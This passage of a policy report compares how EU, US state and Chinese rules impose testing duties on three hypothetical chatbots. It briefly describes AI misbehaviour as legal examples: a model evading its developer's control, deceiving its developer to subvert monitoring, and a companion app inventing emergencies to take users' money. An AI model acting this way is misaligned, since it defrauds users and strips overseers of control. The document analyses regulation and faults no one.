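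If a chatbot is not high-risk, the Act places no general duty on either company to test its product before release. Both must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and both must comply with the Act's bans. One existing ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm, and another covers the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age. These bans give a company good reason to test its chatbot but do not specify any tests.

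#### Telling people that they are talking to AI

The Act's disclosure rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. For Chatbot B, this duty falls on the start-up, as the provider of the system. People who download an app sold as an AI companion presumably know it is AI, but the start-up would be unwise to rely on that if the companion has a human name and face and denies being a machine.

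Providers of systems that generate text, pictures, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to do this. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator, says the extra time does not apply to the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. Neither duty requires a company to find out whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

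#### Why most chatbots are not high-risk

High-risk systems have much heavier duties, including a formal assessment of whether they meet the Act's requirements. The category depends on a system's purpose. It covers safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list does not include general conversation or companionship, so A, B and C are not normally high-risk, no matter how many people use them.

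A change of purpose can make a chatbot high-risk. An employer that set up Chatbot A to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. A companion app that inferred emotions from a user's voice or face might also be high-risk, because Annex III includes emotion recognition based on such biometric data. It does not include inferring sadness from the words of a typed message.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the postponement the package's most consequential change. Lawmakers attributed it to the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up the national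 bodies that would assess compliance.

#### The ban on sexual imagery

The amendments also added two prohibitions, one concerning intimate material made without the consent of the person depicted and the other concerning child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

According to the explanatory recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can break these rules by releasing either a system intended to produce such material or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The rule on intimate material covers realistic depictions of identifiable people in images, video, audio and similar formats, so it probably doesn't cover a companion chatbot that only exchanges text.

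If Chatbot C generates images for users, its maker needs safeguards such as filters, trained refusals and ways to detect abuse, regardless of the model's size. These safeguards must match the state of the art and *demonstrably* prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing it. A company probably could not demonstrate this without trying to defeat its own filters. Under the recitals, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law permits it. The safeguard requirement is probably the closest thing in the amended Act to a product-testing duty for image-generating chatbots, though it covers a narrow kind of harm.

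The same standard takes account of how a company distributes its system. C's maker could follow up reports of misuse, while the original developer of an open-weight image generator has less control once people have downloaded the model.

### Who can check

The AI Office already had sole responsibility for enforcing the model rules. The Omnibus widens its exclusive supervision of products built on those models. According to the final text's recitals, this supervision now covers systems whose provider is in the same corporate group as the model's provider, as well as systems where one company provides both. It also covers the group's own use of those systems. The Commission gains supervisory powers over AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act.

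One European authority, the AI Office, can therefore examine both Chatbot A and its model. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems and can carry out remote or on-site inspections, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. These powers add no testing duty for the chatbot; the AI Office can enforce only the system rules that already apply. National authorities keep some cases. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions such as AI in regulated products, certain high-risk systems, and AI used in law enforcement and the administration of justice.

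For Chatbot B, the AI Office supervises A's model, while a national authority normally supervises the app. If A's developer bought the start-up, the AI Office would supervise both, even if the persona and the code stayed the same. C's maker also answers to a national authority, and the original developer answers to the AI Office for its duties under Article 53.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the model rules. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and in serious cases seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving inaccurate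 information.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It also has to wait for some older models, because developers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's life, so an updated model could keep the 2027 deadline if it came from an old enough pre-training run. The release date of a chatbot, or even of its latest model, is therefore not enough to determine which deadline applies.

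| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test the model for systemic risk | A's developer | A's developer | Nobody |
| Risks those tests must cover | The four listed risks, plus any others the developer identifies | The same, but not B's own persona | None |
| Who must tell users it is AI | A's developer | The start-up | C's maker |
| Who must prevent banned sexual imagery | A's developer | The start-up, for its app | C's maker |
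| Who can check the model | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office, for Article 53 duties |
| Who can check the app | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

The risks in the table are those of a developer that follows the code, assuming that none of the chatbots is high-risk or part of a very large platform and that the exceptions for heavy modification and exclusion from the EU market do not apply.

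Suppose a teenager comes to rely on one of these chatbots and then tells it about thoughts of suicide. A's developer had to consider public mental health when it listed its model's risks, and may have tested for a conversation like this one. B's start-up might learn something useful about the model from the same work, but neither company had to test the conversation with B's persona and memory switched on. Nobody had to test C's model or app for such a conversation. If the teenager died, A's developer would have to report any suspected link to its model within 10 days, whether the teenager had used A or B. The AI Act would not require C's maker to make such a report.

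## Applying US frontier laws to a chatbot

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the largest AI models, and all three leave more to the developer's judgement than the EU does. The laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

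All three combine the compute threshold of 10^26 operations with the $500 million revenue test. Suppose A's developer passes the revenue test and confirms from its own records the estimate of 1.2 x 10^26 operations for its model.

### What California requires

As enacted, California's S.B. 53 imposes two tiers of duties (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Some apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains or starts to train a model above the compute threshold. The others apply only to large frontier developers, which also exceed the revenue threshold.

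| Under S.B. 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
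| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer can supply them without testing anything. A young company with a huge model and little revenue would break the law if it published nothing, but the act sets no civil penalty for such a company.

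Under S.B. 53, a large developer's framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses dangerous levels of capability, which safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or a minimum testing time. A developer could perhaps satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

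The developer is then legally required to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. Suppose one developer promises that five biologists will spend four weeks trying to get weapons advice out of every new model. Another promises to assess biological risk "as appropriate". If each then gives the job to one person for two days, the first has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second probably owes nothing.

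Brookings finds that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. The law makes these voluntary practices harder to drop quietly, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Finding violations will be harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the California attorney general's suspicions. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation, are also small for companies of this size and far below the EU's.

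### When an update needs a new report

Most routine chatbot updates would not require a new transparency report. A developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying means giving a third party access to the model, whether to use it, change it, copy it or combine it with other software. Opening Chatbot A to the public and selling access to B's start-up both count as deployment, but giving the model to outside evaluators for testing does not.

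S.B. 53 leaves "substantially modified" undefined. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide, so A's developer has a good deal of freedom to set its own criteria. Here is how five changes to Chatbot A would probably come out:

- The developer rewrites the standing instructions to make the chatbot warmer. The model is the same, so no report is due.
- It gives the chatbot a memory of past conversations. This is also a change to the software around the model, and no report is due, although it may change how attached people become to the chatbot.
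- It fine-tunes the model to agree with users more readily. The model has changed, but if the framework measures modifications by their effect on dangerous capabilities, this one probably isn't substantial.
- It trains the model further and finds that it has become much better at breaking into computers. A new report is very likely due.
- It moves free users to its 100-billion-parameter model. At 1.2 x 10^25 operations that model is not a frontier model, so no report is due even if it is completely new.

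A developer can include the required information in a system card, the longer document that many companies publish with a new model. A's system card may therefore contain much more than the law requires.

### The catastrophic-risk filter

Even for Chatbot A, the assessments that S.B. 53 makes a large developer summarise concern only catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will play a material part in the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

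1. given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a user of Chatbot A dies by suicide after months of conversations that encouraged it. One death is far below the minimum of 50, and the conversations don't clearly fit any of the three causes. A developer could leave this risk out of its framework and still comply with S.B. 53.

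Sixty such deaths over a year would exceed the minimum, but they would still have to come from a single incident. Lawyers for the families might argue that one faulty update was the incident. They would then need to show that the model's conduct would have been murder or assault if a person had done it, and encouraging suicide is generally a different crime. Emotional dependence is even further from the definition, because a chatbot could make a million people lonelier without causing any death, serious injury or property damage that a court would recognise.

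If the model in a companion app started inventing emergencies to get money from its users, without anybody having told it to, and took $600 from each of two million people, the loss would be $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretence is one of the listed crimes, so this could meet the definition if a court treated the whole episode as one incident. But if the start-up had planned and supervised the fraud, the model would have acted under human oversight, and the same loss would probably fall outside the definition.

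An ordinary conversation most clearly comes within the filter when it provides dangerous information. If Chatbot A could guide a user through making a pathogen, its developer would have to consider that risk under its framework. The definition excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a textbook explanation of how viruses spread doesn't count.

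#### Could one death be a critical safety incident?

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One category of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", for which a single injury can be enough.

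S.B. 53 does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers a chatbot that encourages a suicide. If the developer had trained the model to direct people in crisis to a helpline, and the model repeatedly did the opposite, a family could reasonably argue that the developer had lost control of it. The developer would reply that the model had only given bad answers inside the company's own product, where the company could still switch it off. The surrounding text supports the developer's reading. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model *evading* control, and another category of critical incident covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. A model that kept operating a machine after its operator tried to stop it, and injured someone, would fit the term much better.

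Another category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters that results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole A's model to build an unfiltered companion app, and a user died after the app encouraged self-harm, A's developer would probably have to report the death. If the same conversation had taken place in Chatbot B, whose operator pays for access to the model, A's developer could probably treat the death as outside the act. The EU's code would require a report in both cases if the developer reasonably suspected that its model was involved.

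The public can also report incidents in California, and the office may review these reports. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office publishes only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027.

The whistleblower rules have a similar limit. They protect employees who handle critical safety risks and report either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee with evidence that Chatbot A makes teenagers dependent on it would usually need to rely on another law for protection.

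### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act became more like California's S.B. 53 before it was finalized. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's but kept several provisions of their own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It has the same two tiers of developer as S.B. 53 and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report incidents.

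The main new institution is an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in California's law. For example, the New York office might be able to give developers more detailed disclosure instructions. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

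According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, RAISE applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Offering Chatbot A to New Yorkers probably meets that condition, and its developer does not need an office in the state.

The Illinois General Assembly's official text of S.B. 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework subjects almost word for word. From January 1, 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York.

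The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

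This is a compliance audit, and the auditor does not have to test the model. If A promises two rounds of biological testing a year in its framework, the auditor should check that both took place. The act permits A to leave emotional dependence out of the framework, and if A does so, the auditor has no reason to look into it. The audit could make the published summaries more trustworthy without widening the range of risks they cover.

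Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so three violations could cost a developer $7 million, compared with $3 million in California.

The duties start at different times. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure filing and whistleblower protections as starting in 2027, and the framework and audit in 2028. The statute gives no separate start date for incident reports or transparency reports, so these also appear to start in 2027.

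The filing may be useful to the public because the state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. From 2027 anyone could check whether A's developer is on it. But the list will name companies, so users won't be able to tell from it which of a company's models is answering them.

### California's new laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside auditing in California but don't require developers to undergo it. S.B. 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to determine, by January 1, 2028, how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which would be auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls this a voluntary framework.

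The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, states that nothing in the law requires a company to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit before it develops, deploys or operates an AI system.

S.B. 813 has no compute threshold and covers systems as well as models. B's start-up could ask a designated organisation to assess the whole companion app, including its persona and memory. C's maker could do the same, even though S.B. 53 doesn't apply to its model. Both might want an audit under a standard identified through the law because it would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sued over harm from the app. A company with a bad product might avoid an audit for the same reason.

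A.B. 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must give the companies they audit a signed report and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct through the registry.

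The two laws make more sense as preparation for a later audit requirement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that they are a first step towards AI auditing rules and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote S.B. 53, has predicted that mandatory audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

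| Law | What it adds to S.B. 53 | When | Compulsory outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure filings and an office that can make rules | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Annual compliance audits, 72-hour incident reports, higher repeat penalties | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yes |
| California S.B. 813 | State designation of expert auditors | Procedures and criteria due by January 2028 | No |
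| California A.B. 1405 | A registry and independence rules for auditors | January 2029 | No |

### What the federal level adds

The federal government has so far added a voluntary commitment and several proposals. The commitment is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, whose six signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. If A's developer is one of the six, it could have an outside auditor about a year before Illinois requires one. A signatory that changes its mind faces no statutory penalty under the accord, but if it wrote the same commitment into its California framework, it would have to honour it or risk a fine.

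The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would require assessment by an independent third party. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this with the EU's general reliance on a manufacturer's own declaration that a product conforms. If the final bill uses the states' 10^26 threshold, it would cover the model behind A and B but not the one behind C.

The Frontier Act is further along, since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan formally introduced it in July. A Los Angeles Times column, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), called it the most comprehensive and strongest federal proposal up to then. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require audits and assessments based on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent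 organisations to do the assessments. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that none of the three state laws creates.

WLRN also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut their systems down, including by cutting off users. A's developer could do this for A and B because both run on its servers, but the developer of C's open-weight model could not do it for C.

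#### Whether federal law will override the states

S.B. 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace most of these duties with a single statute. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 discouraged state regulation and called for a uniform national policy, but an executive order can't repeal a state law on its own. States kept legislating, and the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press "we're pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat (Fortune (2026)).

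In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute argues for an override on the grounds that different state rules are costly and confusing. This argument has weakened for the frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common rules everywhere. Most of the remaining differences, such as Illinois's audit requirement, add a task without contradicting another state's rules.

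Opponents of an override worry more about what would replace the state laws. Wiener thinks S.B. 53 would make a good national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it too hard to enforce to serve as one. In mid-November, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) treated federal legislation as a task for the incoming Congress and noted that a strict bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The state laws remain in place until Congress passes a law to replace them.

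States could still have a role under a federal incident-reporting law. California and Illinois can each recognise federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to their own, so that a developer can comply with both state and federal rules through one set of reports. Illinois will do this only if the federal rules also require comparable independent audits.

### The three chatbots under these laws

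A's developer has all the duties of a large frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new flagship, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. From 2028, an auditor must also check its compliance. A subscriber can read those summaries, though the developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Someone on the free plan may be using the smaller model, which the summaries don't have to cover.

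B's start-up has no duties under the frontier laws because it has not trained a frontier model. The laws will probably still affect it through its contract with A's developer. That developer must publish any general restrictions on the model's use, and if its framework relies on filters to prevent weapons advice, it has good reason to forbid customers from removing them. It may also want the start-up to report certain incidents quickly enough for the developer to meet Illinois's 72-hour deadline. None of this requires the start-up to find out how its persona responds to a distressed user.

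Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that risks in the industries that apply AI deserve as much attention as those of frontier models, and that model developers cannot manage these industry risks alone. In the case of B, for example, A's developer could conscientiously carry out every assessment in its framework and still know very little about what happens between the companion and its users.

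C's model falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so neither its original developer nor C's maker has any duties for it under these laws. California encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models, but doesn't require it. The legislature acknowledges in its S.B. 53 findings that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

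Starting with a larger open-weight model might not change much for C's maker. Suppose it had fine-tuned a 400-billion-parameter model whose training had already exceeded 10^26 operations. The same 300 million tokens of training would take 7.2 x 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. S.B. 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the maker would not become one because of computing power someone else had used. Probably nobody would have to report on the more affectionate version inside the app, although the original developer would have had to report on the model it released.

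## Testing duties that attach to the chatbot itself

The makers of Chatbots B and C have almost no duties under the American frontier laws. Other rules apply to the product, whatever the size of its model. California's rules depend on whether a chatbot can meet someone's social needs and whether children can use it. China's depend on whether a service is open to the public, and those in the EU's law on online platforms depend on how many people use it. A small start-up can easily fall under such rules, though many of them don't require testing.

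### What California counts as a companion chatbot

California's first law on companion chatbots, S.B. 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. It leaves out three kinds of bot:

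- those used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help;
- video-game features that can discuss only the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

B and C clearly fit the definition. A probably does too, because the definition depends on what the system can do, however its developer markets it. The productivity exclusion covers only bots with no other use, so A isn't excluded just because many people use it for spreadsheets.

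The definition may cover much more than its drafters intended. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, written just before the bill became law, argues that the definition could cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. Mondaq (2026) also expects that the line between companion and functional chatbots will sometimes be unclear. For example, a bank's help bot that remembers its customers and chats about their weekends would be hard to classify.

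The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot platform available to Californians. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is AI. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of referrals it made.

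None of these duties amounts to testing. An operator could publish a sensible protocol and never check whether the chatbot still follows it after 200 messages. Readers also can't tell from the number of referrals how well the chatbot detects users in danger. If B made 4,000 referrals in a year, it might have identified nearly every user in danger or missed nine in ten. S.B. 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which might lead a careful operator to validate its detection software, but the act sets no maximum error rate.

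Lawsuits may give operators a better reason to test, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York had regulated companion chatbots earlier in 2025 with S-3008C. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes that law's transparency and safety provisions as similar to those of S.B. 243, and S.B. 243 as the first with protections specifically for young people.

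### Risk assessments for chatbots that children can use

S.B. 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, comes much closer to a testing duty. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about methods he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The name suggests that legislators expect the law to cover general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

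OpenAI publicly supported S.B. 1119. The company had earlier proposed a ballot measure on chatbots with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, but the two dropped it after child safety groups and others objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. The California State Assembly says the bill builds on that proposal.

From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows users under 18 must carry out and document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four kinds of harm to consider:

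- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm and describe the operator's methods. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify doing nothing more. The operator must also take and document reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

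The law probably requires some testing, but the operator chooses the tests and there is no pass mark. An operator might argue that "any evaluation" means it only has to summarise the evaluations it ran, even if it ran none. That reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement to justify relying on benchmarks alone, which implies that the operator has at least run benchmarks. A prosecutor could also question whether an assessment with no evaluations was "comprehensive".

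The meaning of "test" is much clearer in a less important part of the act. By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interface with representative samples of children and parents to see whether these users can find and use the safety features. No equivalent provision requires operators to observe how talking to the chatbot affects children.

#### Updates that need a new assessment

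The enacted text ties the risk assessments to releases, although some summaries of the law, including Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, describe them as annual. A "substantial modification" is any update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. After its first assessment, a chatbot would need another only if it were substantially modified, and it could need four in a year if it had four such updates.

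A's developer could probably add a memory of past conversations without a new report under S.B. 53, but under S.B. 1119 it would need to assess the memory first, because that is a change in functionality. Moving free users to a smaller model could also count, since the chatbot would perform differently. A new persona for B is less certain, but a change from a cheerful study partner to a jealous best friend ought to qualify.

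#### Behaviour that an operator must prevent

S.B. 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour when a child is using the chatbot. They include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, using excessive flattery and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, the chatbot must keep no persistent memory of a child's conversations, send no push notifications, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

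This list is much more useful for testing a companion app than the frontier laws' definition of catastrophic risk. B's start-up could create simulated 14-year-old users, have each talk to the companion for an hour, and count how often it discourages them from leaving. The act doesn't require this specific test, but a start-up that had never tried anything similar would struggle to show that its measures were reasonable.

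CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* describes a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. It would have banned companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could *ensure* that the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. No amount of testing can guarantee that a chatbot will never say something, so the vetoed bill might have worked as a ban. S.B. 1119 requires reasonable measures, which a company can show it has taken. Another law signed the same day, S.B. 867, does ban companies for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16.

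#### Audits and enforcement

Large operators must undergo an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that comes later, and every two years after that. They also need an extra audit before any substantial modification that their own assessment finds would increase the risk to children, which gives them a financial reason to conclude that their updates don't increase the risk.

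The auditor's report must describe the operator's measures against each risk and document the tests of whether those measures worked. This goes further than the Illinois audits of frontier developers, which check compliance with a framework the developer wrote for itself. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the audit until 2032, but they must still do the risk assessment. The exemption would cover B's start-up and C's maker.

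The act contains two versions of its audit section. The shorter version should apply because Newsom also signed A.B. 1405, the auditor registry law. That version leaves most of the detailed rules on auditors' independence to A.B. 1405. Auditors do not have to register until January 1, 2029, so unregistered auditors could carry out many of the first audits.

S.B. 1119 has some notable gaps:

- An operator that admits only adults must check ages and publish how it does so, but it owes no risk assessment. A lonely 30-year-old's companion app could go untested.
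- Families can sue over a failure to prevent the listed behaviours, but only a public prosecutor can sue over a missing risk assessment.
- Operators must publish a child safety policy and a summary of any audit, but they can keep the risk assessment private.
- The act repeals S.B. 243's duties towards known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The repeal appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the new protections.

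The penalties could be much larger than those in the frontier laws because they apply per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. B's start-up could owe up to $50 million if it negligently skipped its assessment and a court found that 10,000 children were affected, whereas S.B. 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

### China's tests before a chatbot opens to the public

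China has the clearest example of a government check that chatbots must pass before release. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with regulators before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most open-ended chatbots. The measures contain no compute threshold, so C's small model would not be exempt.

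The technical requirements support the measures with more specific and practical rules, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an early draft. The current version is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

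A typical filing goes roughly like this:

1. The provider prepares a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and three banks of test questions.
2. It checks its training data, its model and the safety measures in its service against the standard.
3. It submits the assessment and supporting documents to the cyberspace office in its province, which reviews them and can test the service for itself.
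4. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator, makes the final review. If it accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list and can open.
5. The provider assesses the model again after each important update.

A company whose product merely calls a model that has already been filed can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

#### The questions and the pass marks

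The standard sets out three tests of the model's answers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

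The 90% pass mark is in the standard's main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, but following the appendix is presumably still the safest way for a company to get its filing accepted.

A chatbot could pass the second test by refusing every question about China, but it would then fail the third, whose question bank must include questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. With samples of 300 questions, each test allows the model at most 15 errors, which are answers in the second test and refusals in the third.

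#### What the tests look for

The first eight of the 31 risks are kinds of content that violate "socialist core values". These include inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, and promoting separatism, terrorism, violence or pornography. Another nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as disclosing trade secrets), violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counselling.

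The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 however it likes.

The standard requires only 20 questions on some risks, including endangering someone's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only 20 on that risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model could answer all ten dangerously and still score 99% if it answered the rest well. The standard has no separate pass mark for each risk, so a good overall score is weak evidence about how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

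The main test also measures the model more than the finished chatbot. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a provider cannot reach 90% by adding a filter afterwards. This is a demanding test of the model, but it means that even in China, where the duty falls on whoever offers the service, the main score leaves out some of the software that turns a model into a product. The minimums also count individual questions rather than long conversations.

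Other parts of the assessment do examine the service. If children can use it, their guardians must be able to set limits, such as a maximum usage time, and the assessor checks that the interface allows this. Providers must also employ staff to monitor the service, in numbers suited to its size.

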